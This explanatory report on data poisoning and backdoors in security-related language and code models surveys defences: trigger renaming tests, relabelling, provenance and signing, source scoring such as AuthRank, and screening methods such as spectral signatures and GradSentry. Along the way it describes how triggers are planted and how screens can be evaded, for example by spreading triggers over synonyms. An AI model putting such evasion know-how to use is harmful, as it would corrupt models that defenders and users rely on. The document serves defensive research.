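A language model can rewrite the code without fixed rules. Ye and colleagues tried ten models on 100 poisoned examples for each type of attack. The models removed 48 to 77 per cent of the style triggers and 78 to 100 per cent of the inserted ones. Llama3-70B removed the most style triggers and Qwen2.5-14B the fewest, although the paper's text calls Qwen2.5-14B the most effective. A rewriting model might also fix the flaw that the label describes, so the team would have to check the label again.

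### Testing a detector by renaming

A team can also rename variables to test a detector it has already trained. The function below reserves space for 64 characters and copies in text that may be longer, so it is vulnerable whatever its variables are called.

```
function save_note(text):
    marigold = space for 64 characters
    copy all of text into marigold
```

Suppose a detector calls this function safe. The team changes one name at a time, asks again, and repeats the test on a fixed version that checks the length first. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

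| Name of the storage space | Length check | Detector's probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| marigold | No | 6% |
| buffer | No | 92% |
| tulip | No | 90% |
| marigold | Yes | 4% |
| buffer | Yes | 11% |

The first three rows contain the same program, but the detector's answer depends on the name. "Tulip" is there to rule out that any unusual name would make the detector answer "safe". The last row shows that the detector can recognise a fix when "marigold" is absent. The team should then find every training example that contains "marigold" and check its label and origin. The name could be a planted trigger or come from a careful project whose code really is safe.

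Renaming variables can reveal a backdoor only in code that already contains the trigger. A poisoned training set does contain it, so a team can rename the variables in every function labelled safe and check whether the model's answer changes to "vulnerable". For a training set the size of Devign's, this takes at most about 22,000 extra queries. Finding a trigger in a finished model is much harder when none of the team's code contains it.

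Lee and colleagues' selection method uses a similar comparison to help the attacker. In poisoned models, masking a dead-code trigger changed the output 13 to 52 times as much as masking an equally long piece of other code. This suggests defenders could use the comparison too, although Lee and colleagues already knew where the trigger was.

### Static analysis and tests

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find unreachable lines and unused variables. Sun and colleagues therefore consider inserted statements easier to detect than renamed identifiers. Static analysis would not flag a valid name or an equivalent loop. Legitimate programs also contain dead code, such as old debugging statements, so a finding is a reason to inspect the file but not proof of poisoning.

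A team training a code generator should run the analyser on the answers it wants the model to learn. Tran and colleagues used the analyser CodeQL to confirm that their poisoned answers were vulnerable, so a team that ran CodeQL on the same data would have found them. CodeQL would be less likely to catch code rewritten as in CodeBreaker, or the documentation text used in TrojanPuzzle. Removing documentation would counter TrojanPuzzle, but the generator would then learn less about what code is for.

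For a detector, the training set is supposed to contain vulnerable code. A warning matters there mainly when the function's label is "safe".

Ordinary tests would catch the patch with an infinite loop in Lee and colleagues' repair experiment, because the program would never finish, but they would miss a trigger that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Insecure code also usually passes these tests, because they check that a program does its job with normal input. A security test is more useful because both labels have good support if an attack works on the function labelled vulnerable and fails on the fixed version. But a team will have such a test for only some of its functions.

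### Relabelling and ordinary errors

Independent relabelling is the most direct check on the poison that Lee and colleagues used, because every poisoned function in their detector experiments had the wrong label. The person relabelling should see a normalised version of each function, without its original label. A second detector is a poor substitute because it may have been trained on the same data, and Huang and colleagues' results show how often a detector can misclassify fixed code as vulnerable. Relabelling doesn't catch clean-label poison, such as safe functions that all contain a name chosen by the attacker, but normalising the names would still remove that trigger.

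Vulnerability datasets contain many wrong labels even without an attack. Builders often collect functions from commits that fixed a vulnerability, but such a commit may also change functions that were never vulnerable. Huang and colleagues chose three datasets partly because an earlier study had found that more than half the labels in each were correct, a standard that allows almost half to be wrong.

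Ordinary labelling errors make poisoned examples harder to detect. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 functions labelled safe, of which 500 are vulnerable and were mislabelled by mistake. If an attacker adds 21 more vulnerable functions labelled safe, the error rate rises from 5.0 to 5.2 per cent. A team that checks a sample and accepts an error rate of about 5 per cent as normal will leave the poison in place. Relabelling every function and correcting all 521 errors will remove it, even if the team cannot tell which errors were deliberate.

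When two of their datasets disagreed about a function, Huang and colleagues kept the label from the dataset with the better accuracy record. This rule is reasonable for honest mistakes, but if an attacker poisoned the preferred dataset, the poisoned labels would be kept whenever the two disagreed. A team should keep both labels on file, because the disagreement may be the only sign that something is wrong.

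If the team can't correct every error, it should group the errors by shared names, code patterns and contributors. Honest mistakes may cluster too, for instance when one large commit produced many wrong labels, but the team can usually see that in the commit history. It is much harder to explain as an accident when code samples from unrelated projects share one rare name and are all wrongly labeled "safe".

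## Recording data origins and judging threat reports

A team needs to know where each example came from to compare a function with its original commit or remove every example that came from an altered report. The source inventory describes whole feeds, so the team also needs a provenance record for each item. It has to create this record when the item arrives, because details such as the download time are hard to reconstruct later.

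### What a provenance record contains

The record below is for an invented training example, a question and answer that a language model wrote from a threat report.

| Field | Example | What the team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A security company's blog, with the page's full address | Find every item from a source that turns out to be bad |
| Retrieval time | 14 March 2026, 09:20 UTC | Check whether an attacker controlled the source at that moment |
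| Cryptographic hash | A SHA-256 code for the original page | Detect later changes to the saved copy |
| Licence | Allows reuse with credit | Decide whether to keep and share the text |
| Labeller | The model that wrote the answer, with its version | Find every answer from a faulty labeller |
| Transformations | Text extraction, then pair 7 of 15 from this report | Link the example to its original |
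| Reviewer | Analyst 12, who read the pair but not the report | See what a person actually checked |
| Training runs | The run that produced triage model 4 | Find the models that learned from the item |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the team calculates the hash when the file arrives, it can detect only later changes. If the dataset's publisher calculated a hash when it first checked the file, the team can also detect changes made between that check and the download. This would stop the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the files there.

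The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote a data security sheet with the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI and their British and New Zealand counterparts. The sheet advises teams to discard any download that fails the hash check. This is harder with web pages, because a page's hash can change at every visit just because an advertisement changed. The team should therefore keep a copy of the original page as well as its hash. If the licence forbids this, the team can still use the hash to detect that the page has changed, but not to see what changed.

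The transformations field requires the most care. When someone cleans, translates or rewrites an item, the new version should get its own entry that points back to the old one. If the new version replaces the old one, nobody can later tell whether a false claim was in the original report or the rewriting model added it.

An attacker who can edit these records can hide where an item came from. The agencies therefore recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. They accept that a team may sometimes have to delete outdated material.

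### Signatures, versions and bills of materials

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed the file and that it has not changed since. A team can sign a whole dataset at once by listing the hash of every example in one file, called a manifest, and signing that file. If someone then alters an example, its hash will no longer match the manifest, and if they change the manifest to match, the signature check will fail.

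*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on poisoning models that classify vehicle sounds, applies a more compact scheme, the Merkle tree, to dataset provenance. The scheme hashes each item, then hashes the results two at a time until a single hash remains. For the 54,928 pairs in CyberLLMInstruct, this takes 16 rounds. A supplier could prove that one pair belongs to the signed dataset by disclosing about 16 hashes, without revealing the other pairs.

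Each version of a dataset gets its own manifest, which includes the hash of the previous manifest. Comparing two versions shows which items were added, removed or changed. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends version control to track such changes. The joint sheet from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners adds that whoever revises the data should sign the revision. The team should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the data.

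The training system then writes a run record with the training code version, the settings, and the hashes of the dataset manifest and the base model. When the run ends, it adds the hash of the finished model.

Model signing protects a finished model on its way to users. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. It can sign through Sigstore, a public signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The signer has no long-lived secret key to protect, and a company can watch the log for signatures others make in its name. But anyone who takes over the account can also sign. OWASP warns that some model files can run harmful code as soon as a program loads them, so users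 should check the signature before opening the model.

A bill of materials lists the components in a product. For an AI system, it can list the base model, datasets, adapters and software, with a hash for each. If a dataset turns out to be corrupt, a buyer can search its suppliers' lists for the dataset's hash instead of asking every supplier. CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, has a version for machine learning.

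Together, these measures trace the delivered model back to the original documents, but they depend on people recording each step honestly. The insider described earlier could record a clean manifest and train on something else. Repeating the run would seldom show whether this had happened, since small differences in calculation usually give slightly different weights even with the same data. It helps if the training system creates and signs the run record automatically, under an account that the people preparing the data cannot use.

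### Tracing a corrupt source

Suppose the security blog in the example record announces that an intruder controlled its website from 3 to 20 March. The team searches its records for pages it retrieved from the blog in that period and finds 40. A language model had written 15 training pairs from each page, so 600 pairs are suspect.

The team then marks the 600 pairs and follows the records forward, marking every dataset version that contains any of them, every model trained on those versions, and everything made with those models. It repeats this until it finds nothing new.

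| Model | Inputs | Exposed to the suspect pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model 3 | Dataset version 3, from February | No |
| Triage model 4 | Dataset version 4, with the 600 pairs | Yes, directly |
| A customer's adapter | Triage model 4 and the customer's own tickets | Yes, through the base model |
| Phishing model 1 | Emails that triage model 4 labelled | Possibly, through the labels |
| Triage model 5 | Dataset version 5, without the blog, starting from the weights of model 4 | Yes, through the weights |

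Searching the datasets for the blog's name would have found only triage model 4. Model 5 is the easiest to miss, because the team had already stopped using the blog and its latest dataset is clean.

An exposed model has not necessarily learned anything harmful. The team can narrow the search by comparing its 40 saved pages with the blog's own backups. If three pages differ, 45 pairs remain. That is within the range of 20 to 50 examples in which the "Sure" backdoor took hold, so the team has good reason to withdraw the exposed models while it tests them. Without records, it would have to treat all five models as suspect.

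### Official guidance and the law

Most official guidance recommends these measures without requiring them. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages operators of critical infrastructure and other organisations to review the joint sheet. NIST also describes its guidelines on attacks against AI, revised in 2025, as voluntary. The previous edition recommended provenance and integrity checks as well as cleaning the training data, according to *AI Under Fire*, a summary by the security company Venafi.

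The joint sheet tells buyers to ask dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked for poisoned data can truthfully certify this. The agencies also say suppliers should ideally describe how they filtered the data and provide test results, which would be much more informative than the certificate alone.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That did little in the later fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, where the extra data did not contain the trigger.

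The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance suggests an attack, while a gradual one suggests that its inputs have drifted from the training data. But many backdoors cause no visible change in ordinary performance. OWASP's advice to monitor the training loss has a similar weakness, since the loss did not show how well the backdoor worked in the runs that Pallakonda and colleagues compared.

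Guidance issued in 2026 focuses on bills of materials. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first list of minimum elements for AI systems, to supplement the lists that suppliers already provide for ordinary software. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), lists models, datasets, performance indicators and AI-specific infrastructure among the additions. CISA said the elements are neither exhaustive nor mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

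CISA and its partners also updated the requirements for ordinary software, replacing a 2021 US list of minimum elements, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. Separate NSA guidance on AI supply chains counts training data as a component. It also refers readers to the CycloneDX format for machine learning, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

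It is unclear how many organisations follow this advice. The closest evidence is Evertz and colleagues' review of precautions missing from research papers, but it did not count provenance records or give an adoption rate for companies.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It does not specifically require hashes, signatures or bills of materials.

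Many security models will fall outside this duty. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion would normally cover a malware detector or a model that sorts alerts. However, a recital only guides how the law is interpreted, and this one concerns only the infrastructure category. A model that monitors employees for insider threats could still be high-risk under the Act's rules on managing workers.

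The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

### Authentic reports that are false

A valid signature on a threat report proves that the holder of a particular key signed that exact text. The report may still be wrong, just as authentic antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal can be. An honest security company may blame the wrong country because the attackers left misleading clues in their code. An attacker can also invent a security company, publish a false report in its name and sign it correctly. The joint sheet likewise warns that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, do not establish whether the content is true.

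Expert readers may not notice a false report either. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, the model wrote the rest. In one case, it described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

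Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, then judged whether texts were genuine or fake. Each read 28 genuine texts and 28 generated ones, but never a genuine text together with its fake counterpart.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| 280 ratings of genuine texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| 280 ratings of generated texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

The readers accepted the fakes slightly more often than the genuine texts, though a gap of five points could be chance. They were right in 266 of 560 cases, or 47.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. (The paper's text gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, which does not match its own counts.)

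The participants could not use a search engine or any other outside source, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a fake just by reading it. An analyst at work could have looked up APT41. The fakes they recognised contained more language errors, which newer models are less likely to make. *Can LLM-generated misinformation be detected* (2025), cited in the AuthRank paper discussed below, also concluded that people, whatever their background, could not distinguish generated threat reports from real ones.

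Ranade and colleagues also gave a fake text about the SolarWinds attack, a large compromise of network-management software, to a system that extracts facts into a database. The system added two false attack techniques to its SolarWinds entry, and a search for the campaign's techniques then returned them alongside genuine ones. An administrator could fix this by deleting the two false techniques. The researchers did not test how training a language model on their fakes would change its answers.

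### Scoring the source

If the text offers so few clues, a team can look at who published it and who supports it. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) made an early proposal of this kind in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and had graduate students label a sample as credible or not. After dropping posts on which the students disagreed too much, they had 953 credible posts and 253 non-credible ones.

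Their system combined two classifiers. One used the security terms in a post, and the other used details such as its length, its age, the reputation of its links and the author's standing on Reddit. Each post also got a reputation score,

s = 1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ is its distance from the centre of the credible posts and d₂ its distance from the centre of the non-credible ones, both measured from the security terms. A post claiming that an exploit for some website software "just works" scored 0.79. A sarcastic post about a botched repair to a cryptocurrency scored 0.10. The score measures resemblance to earlier posts, so a false claim in the usual style can score well.

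On a balanced set, the combined classifier was right 71.5 per cent of the time. It accepted 26 per cent of the non-credible posts and rejected 31 per cent of the credible ones. At those rates, if 100 posts in a feed of 10,000 were non-credible, it would accept 26 of them and reject about 3,000 credible posts. It also rated older posts and active authors as more credible, which works against newcomers with urgent warnings and can be exploited by an attacker who builds up an account over time.

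Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, score documents by how much support they have from other documents. Their method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports often lack explicit links, so a language model compares pairs of similar reports and estimates, from 0 to 1, how far the newer one continues the discussion in the older one. That number becomes the weight of an inferred citation from the newer report to the older one. With n documents in the collection, the authority of document d is

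α(d) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × Σ s(e, d) × α(e).

The sum covers every document e that cites d, and s(e, d) is the share of e's total citation weight that goes to d.

In a collection of four reports, B and C both continue an older report A, while a poisoned report P has no connections. B, C and P each score 0.15 / 4, or 0.0375. A also receives 85 per cent of the scores of B and C, which brings it to about 0.101. A therefore ranks well above P, but the genuine reports B and C rank no higher than P because no later report has built on them yet. If the attacker publishes two more reports that continue P, P ties with A.

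AuthRank adjusts this score for age and authorship. After a chosen period, a document's authority falls by 1 per cent of its original value each month. The system then adds the average authority of the authors' earlier documents, so a new report from an established author starts higher. Finally, it rescales all the results to run from 0 to 1.

When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the passages most similar to it, twice as many as it needs. It then keeps the half with the highest AuthRank scores and gives them to the language model, with the scores and instructions to prefer authoritative sources. AuthRank thus protects documents fetched at answer time, but it does not change the model's weights or clean its training data.

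Jia and colleagues first tested the method on MS MARCO, a general question-answering dataset, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases. The dataset has no dates or author names, so this result reflects only the inferred citations.

They then collected about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and encyclopaedia articles, and wrote five questions about known hacking groups. For each question, they added ten poisoned passages that supported a false answer.

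| Question | Top genuine source | Top poisoned source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's country | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| Whether a state sponsors Fancy Bear | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | None retrieved | 0.22 | Declined to answer |
| What "Scattered Spider" means | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

The results for these questions include no baseline without AuthRank. The language model may also have learned during pretraining that Cozy Bear is Russian, in which case the scores only partly explain the results.

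A final test avoided that problem with an invented domain. The attacker, who planned to use the domain for malware, first published a blog post calling it harmless. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post, which had an authority score of 0.05, and classified the domain as benign. With AuthRank, a different document ranked first and the model answered that it did not know. That answer is better, but this was a single case.

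Jia and colleagues describe their threat-report tests as illustrative and did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the scoring. An attacker who knows about it could imitate a respected author or publish a series of reports that support one another, as in the example with P.

### Using such a score on training data

A team could calculate the same scores before fine-tuning and exclude reports below a cutoff. Jia and colleagues did not test this, and their figures suggest that choosing a cutoff would be difficult. The top poisoned passage about Lazarus Group scored 0.33, while the legitimate document that ranked first in the domain test scored 0.21. A cutoff high enough to exclude the poisoned passage would also have excluded the legitimate document, although the two scores come from different questions.

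A report's low score can make the model cautious when it answers a question. In training, a doubtful claim that passes the cutoff counts as much as a well-supported one unless the team writes the score into the training text. If another publisher later refutes the report, the decision to use it is also harder to reverse after training.

A report may also plant a backdoor without making any false claims. An attacker could write accurate reports that all pair an unusual phrase with the answer they want the model to learn. AuthRank could give these reports high scores, because other reports would support their facts and AuthRank does not look for triggers.

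Support from several sources is useful only if they are independent. For web data with no trusted curator, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend trusting an item only when it appears on many sites. If three companies investigate an attack independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 per cent. If two of them instead repeat the first company's report, the chance that all three reports contain the mistake is 10 per cent. The provenance record should therefore name the original investigation behind a report as well as the site where the team found it.

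An analyst can also split a report into separate claims and check those that can be tested. Running a malware sample can confirm which server it contacts, and a software vendor can confirm which versions of a program have a flaw. Claims about who ordered an attack are much harder to check, so a team may prefer to train a model to present them as one company's assessment.

A team can keep unconfirmed reports in the searchable collection and out of the training set. OWASP recommends a similar arrangement for user-supplied information, because a team can correct a database without retraining the model. The model can then retrieve a new warning the day it appears, while the team waits for a second investigation before training on it.

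## Screening a dataset for poisoned examples

An accurate report from a known publisher can still carry a trigger, so a team also has to check the examples themselves for poison. Screening methods score every example and set aside the highest-scoring ones. The methods that need the least compute only count words, while others examine how a model processes each example. All of them assume poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones.

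### Counting words

Raghuram and Kesidis proposed a test for fine-tuned models that choose between known classes. It looks for words that are common in one class and rare in the others. For a word w and a class c, the score is

log [ P(w | c) / P(w | other classes) ],

where P(w | c) is the word's share of all the words in class c. A small constant stands in for a count of zero. The team leaves out very common words such as "and", ranks the rest by score and keeps perhaps the top 100. It then inserts each of these into examples from the other classes and runs the fine-tuned model on them. If most of the answers change to c, the word is probably a trigger. The team has to repeat this for every class, because it doesn't know which one an attacker would choose.

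The researchers tested this on FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They added an ordinary adverb to 5 per cent of the positive reviews and kept the labels correct. The adverb had the highest score of any word, 2.71, but the next word was close at 2.34. The insertion step gave a much clearer result. Adding the adverb to negative training reviews changed 91 per cent of the poisoned model's answers to positive, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

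Raghuram and Kesidis had to loosen the cutoff and test more candidates to handle wrong labels or synonyms. When they replaced one word of a trigger with a synonym, the backdoor still worked in 67 to nearly 100 per cent of cases. An attacker can therefore spread a trigger over several synonyms, so that each scores lower. Testing single words can also miss a trigger that is a phrase. One three-word trigger worked on 99 per cent of reviews, but one of its words alone worked on only 21 per cent. A team would have to insert combinations of words as well, and 100 candidate words make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

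Security data would add many false candidates. Suppose the two classes contain equally many words and a count of zero is replaced with 0.5. A user name that appears ten times in benign alerts and never in malicious ones then scores log(10 / 0.5), or 3.0. Any server name or file hash with the same counts gets the same score. The insertion step may not rule these out, because a model can correctly learn that alerts from the company's backup server are harmless.

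### Clusters and outliers inside the model

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, while computing its output. Two older methods train a model on the suspect data and then compare the examples' representations.

Activation clustering takes each example's activations from the model's last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and uses them to split the examples into two groups. It assumes that the model uses different neurons to answer poisoned examples than clean ones. However, it produces two groups even if every example is clean.

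Spectral signatures look for outliers instead. Among examples with the same label, let R(x) be the representation of x, R̄ the average representation, and v the direction in which the representations vary most. The outlier score is

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

the squared distance from the average, measured along v. In the original version, the team removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the poisoned ones it expects. A later version for code uses several directions.

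Near-duplicates can distort this score. Suppose 1,000 alerts are labeled "benign", of which 900 are ordinary, 80 are almost identical alerts from the company's own vulnerability scanner, and 20 are poisoned. For simplicity, each representation has only two numbers: (0, 0) for ordinary alerts, (5, 0) for the scanner's and (0, 5) for the poisoned ones. The average is (0.4, 0.1). Because the scanner's group is larger than the poisoned one, v points almost exactly along the first axis.

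| Alerts | Score using one direction | Score using two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80 from the scanner | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 20 poisoned | 0.3 | 24.2 |

If the team scores alerts along one direction, the 30 highest-scoring alerts all come from the scanner, but adding a second direction brings all 20 poisoned alerts into the top 30. A real corpus has many groups of similar examples, including phishing campaigns and malware families, so the poison may show up only in a much later direction. Removing near-duplicates before scoring helps. In this example, v would point towards the poison if the team kept only two scanner alerts.

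Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested how much the method's settings matter. They trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 to summarise ordinary Python functions and planted a backdoor that produced the same reassuring summary whenever a function contained the trigger. The trigger was fixed, varied at random, or adapted to each function. They tried 28 settings against each attack. For each setting, they removed the flagged examples, retrained the model and measured how often the backdoor still worked. The usual setting used ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had planted.

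| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied at random | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied at random | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

At a 1 per cent poisoning rate, both settings cut attack success to zero for every trigger. The best setting therefore did better in five of the nine cases, although the paper reports six. The researchers found that setting by testing against attacks they already knew, which a defender cannot do.

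The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate, so a team that doesn't know the rate can't tell how many to use. At 1 per cent, the backdoor survived 98 per cent of the time on average with three directions or fewer, and 11 per cent with ten or more. At higher rates, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Removing most of the poisoned examples may not disable a backdoor. Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at a 1 per cent poisoning rate. After they screened the data with 50 directions, 99.92 per cent of the remaining examples were clean, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

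In the paper's main tests, attack success correlated much more strongly with the share of remaining data that was clean (0.76) than with the share of poison caught (0.31). One reason is that catching 80 per cent of the poison leaves 20 poisoned examples if there were 100, but 200 if there were 1,000. At a single poisoning rate, the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, but they did not, and the paper doesn't explain why. A team can calculate either measure only for poison it planted itself.

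The outlier score also seemed to depend on code length. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions the method missed were longer on average than those it caught, while with CodeT5 they were shorter. Screening with both models might therefore catch more poisoned functions than screening with either alone.

### Poison without a trigger

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Cristina Improta tested these methods on poison that had no trigger. The training set paired about 1,200 descriptions of Python tasks with code that performs them. In the poisoned pairs, working code with a security flaw replaced the secure version, and the description stayed the same.

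At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, 60 examples were poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged about 120 examples, which included 17 of the poisoned ones with the model CodeT5+ and six with CodeBERT. Six is the number expected from choosing 120 examples at random.

Activation clustering was erratic. On clean data, one version flagged 1 per cent of the examples and another flagged 61 per cent. Even at a 20 per cent poisoning rate, no version had an F1 score above 0.40, where 1 is perfect. A static analyser did best, probably because it looks for the security flaw itself rather than for anything unusual. At the 5 per cent rate, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and raised 80 false alarms.

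*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar failure on general text. Three anomaly detectors screened 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones that were well written and on topic. Each detector ran on the questions, the answers, and both together, flagging 2 per cent of the data each time. Flagging the same number at random would have found about two poisoned examples, but most of the nine combinations of detector and input found none.

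### Screening by gradient

An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients in a four-step method for screening fine-tuning data. Computing a gradient takes more work than computing a representation, but the team does not have to train a model on the suspect data first.

1. Compute the example's gradient for the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. This gradient is a large matrix, so the method keeps only an eighth of its rows and columns.
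2. Find the 16 largest singular values of the matrix, σ₁ to σ₁₆. They measure how much of the change lies in each of 16 independent directions.
3. Divide each value by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculate H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.
4. Flag the example if H is above a threshold.

H is 0 if all of the change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have a higher H because the model learns both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them at the same time. If the distribution of scores has two peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it is 0.7.

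The tests of GradSentry, a screening method, used Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on four general question-answering datasets, with four kinds of trigger and a 10 per cent poisoning rate. The backdoor made the model add a malicious link to its answer. Without screening, the attack succeeded between 50 and 99.5 per cent of the time. GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and attack success fell to zero. It also found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1 to 90 per cent. Screening took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 17 to 42 minutes for 50,000 examples.

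False alarm rates varied more. On clean data, GradSentry flagged 0.06 per cent of the examples in two datasets, 0.6 per cent in another and 10.6 per cent in WebQA, a set of web-search questions. Two clustering methods flagged between 4 and 48 per cent.

In all these tests, the poison added the same long ending to an answer, so the tests don't rule out that GradSentry partly detected the extra length. The method's mathematics also implies that it would fail on short labels. The gradient for the last layer is a sum with one term per answer token, and each term lies in a single direction. If the team trains only on a one-token answer such as "benign", H is therefore 0 for every example, clean or poisoned. An answer needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7. GradSentry could not have screened the triage data of Karlsen and Eilertsen, who trained on a one-token label.

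Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade GradSentry by padding the question and putting part of the genuine answer before the link. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples. The researchers did not test an attacker who chooses examples for their low H.

### Screening prompts and hardware code together

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) screened both halves of each training pair, the written description of a computer circuit and the code that defines it. The poisoned examples taught models to add hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, when a description contained a trigger.

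SafeTune uses two classifiers to screen pairs of descriptions and circuit code. One scores the description's wording for signs of a trigger. The other turns the code into a graph of how data moves through the circuit and estimates the probability of a Trojan. SafeTune removes pairs with suspicious code, then rewrites each remaining description in several ways and keeps the version with the lowest risk score.

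This screening hardly reduced attack success, which fell from 94 to 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96 to 94 per cent for CodeLlama-13B. Judging by the results for each of the five circuit types, that was five fewer successful attacks out of 125 test prompts for Qwen and one fewer for CodeLlama. Most of SafeTune's benefit came from rewriting users' prompts after training. That step alone cut attack success to 37 per cent for Qwen and 40 per cent for CodeLlama, and adding the screening lowered it to 33 and 37 per cent.

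The screening should have had an advantage in this test, because the poisoned examples and the Trojan classifier's training examples came from the same pool of 70 Trojan designs. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how many poisoned pairs the screening missed.

### Why security data cause false alarms

Of these experiments, only Improta's and SafeTune's used security material, and both involved code. The word-frequency test used reviews, GradSentry used general questions and answers, and Le and colleagues used ordinary Python. None screened alerts, logs or threat reports. The closest evidence for malware comes from Severi and colleagues, who tried an outlier filter that flagged almost twice as many good files as poisoned ones.

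Outlier tests work best when clean examples resemble one another. Film reviews do to some extent, but a security corpus contains file hashes and domain names that may each appear only once. Attackers and administrators both encode commands as long runs of letters and digits, which look unusual next to ordinary text. The first few examples of a new attack technique are also outliers, and they may be among the most valuable in the dataset. A poisoned example may score no higher on an outlier test than any of these clean examples.

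A team can reduce the problem by screening different kinds of text separately, such as exploit code and product manuals. It can also replace hashes and addresses with neutral placeholders before calculating the scores. That would hide a trigger that is itself a hash or an address, so the team should screen the original text as well.

### What a detector's flags are worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags about 2,725 examples, of which about 238, or 8.7 per cent, are poisoned. An analyst who spends two minutes on each flagged example would need about 91 hours to read them all.

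About 12 poisoned examples remain in the dataset after screening. That is fewer than the 20 to 50 that successfully implanted the "Sure" backdoor, but more than the five copies that made several Android detectors misclassify one app. An attacker who expects the screening could plant 1,000 examples so that 50 remain.

Using a second, equally good detector changes the numbers considerably, provided the two make independent mistakes.

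| Examples to review | Flagged | Poisoned among them | Share poisoned | Poison left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one detector used alone | 2,725 | 238 | 8.7% | 12 |
| Flagged by both detectors | 350 | 226 | 64% | 24 |
| Flagged by at least one of the two | 5,100 | 249 | 4.9% | Fewer than 1 |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on a model's representations, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. A word count and a static analyser probably share fewer mistakes because they have less in common.

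The false-alarm rate also depends on the data. If GradSentry caught all 250 poisoned examples, it would also flag about 30 clean ones at its lowest published false-alarm rate and about 5,300 at its highest. A team therefore has to measure the rate on a sample of its own data that analysts have checked.

### A review procedure

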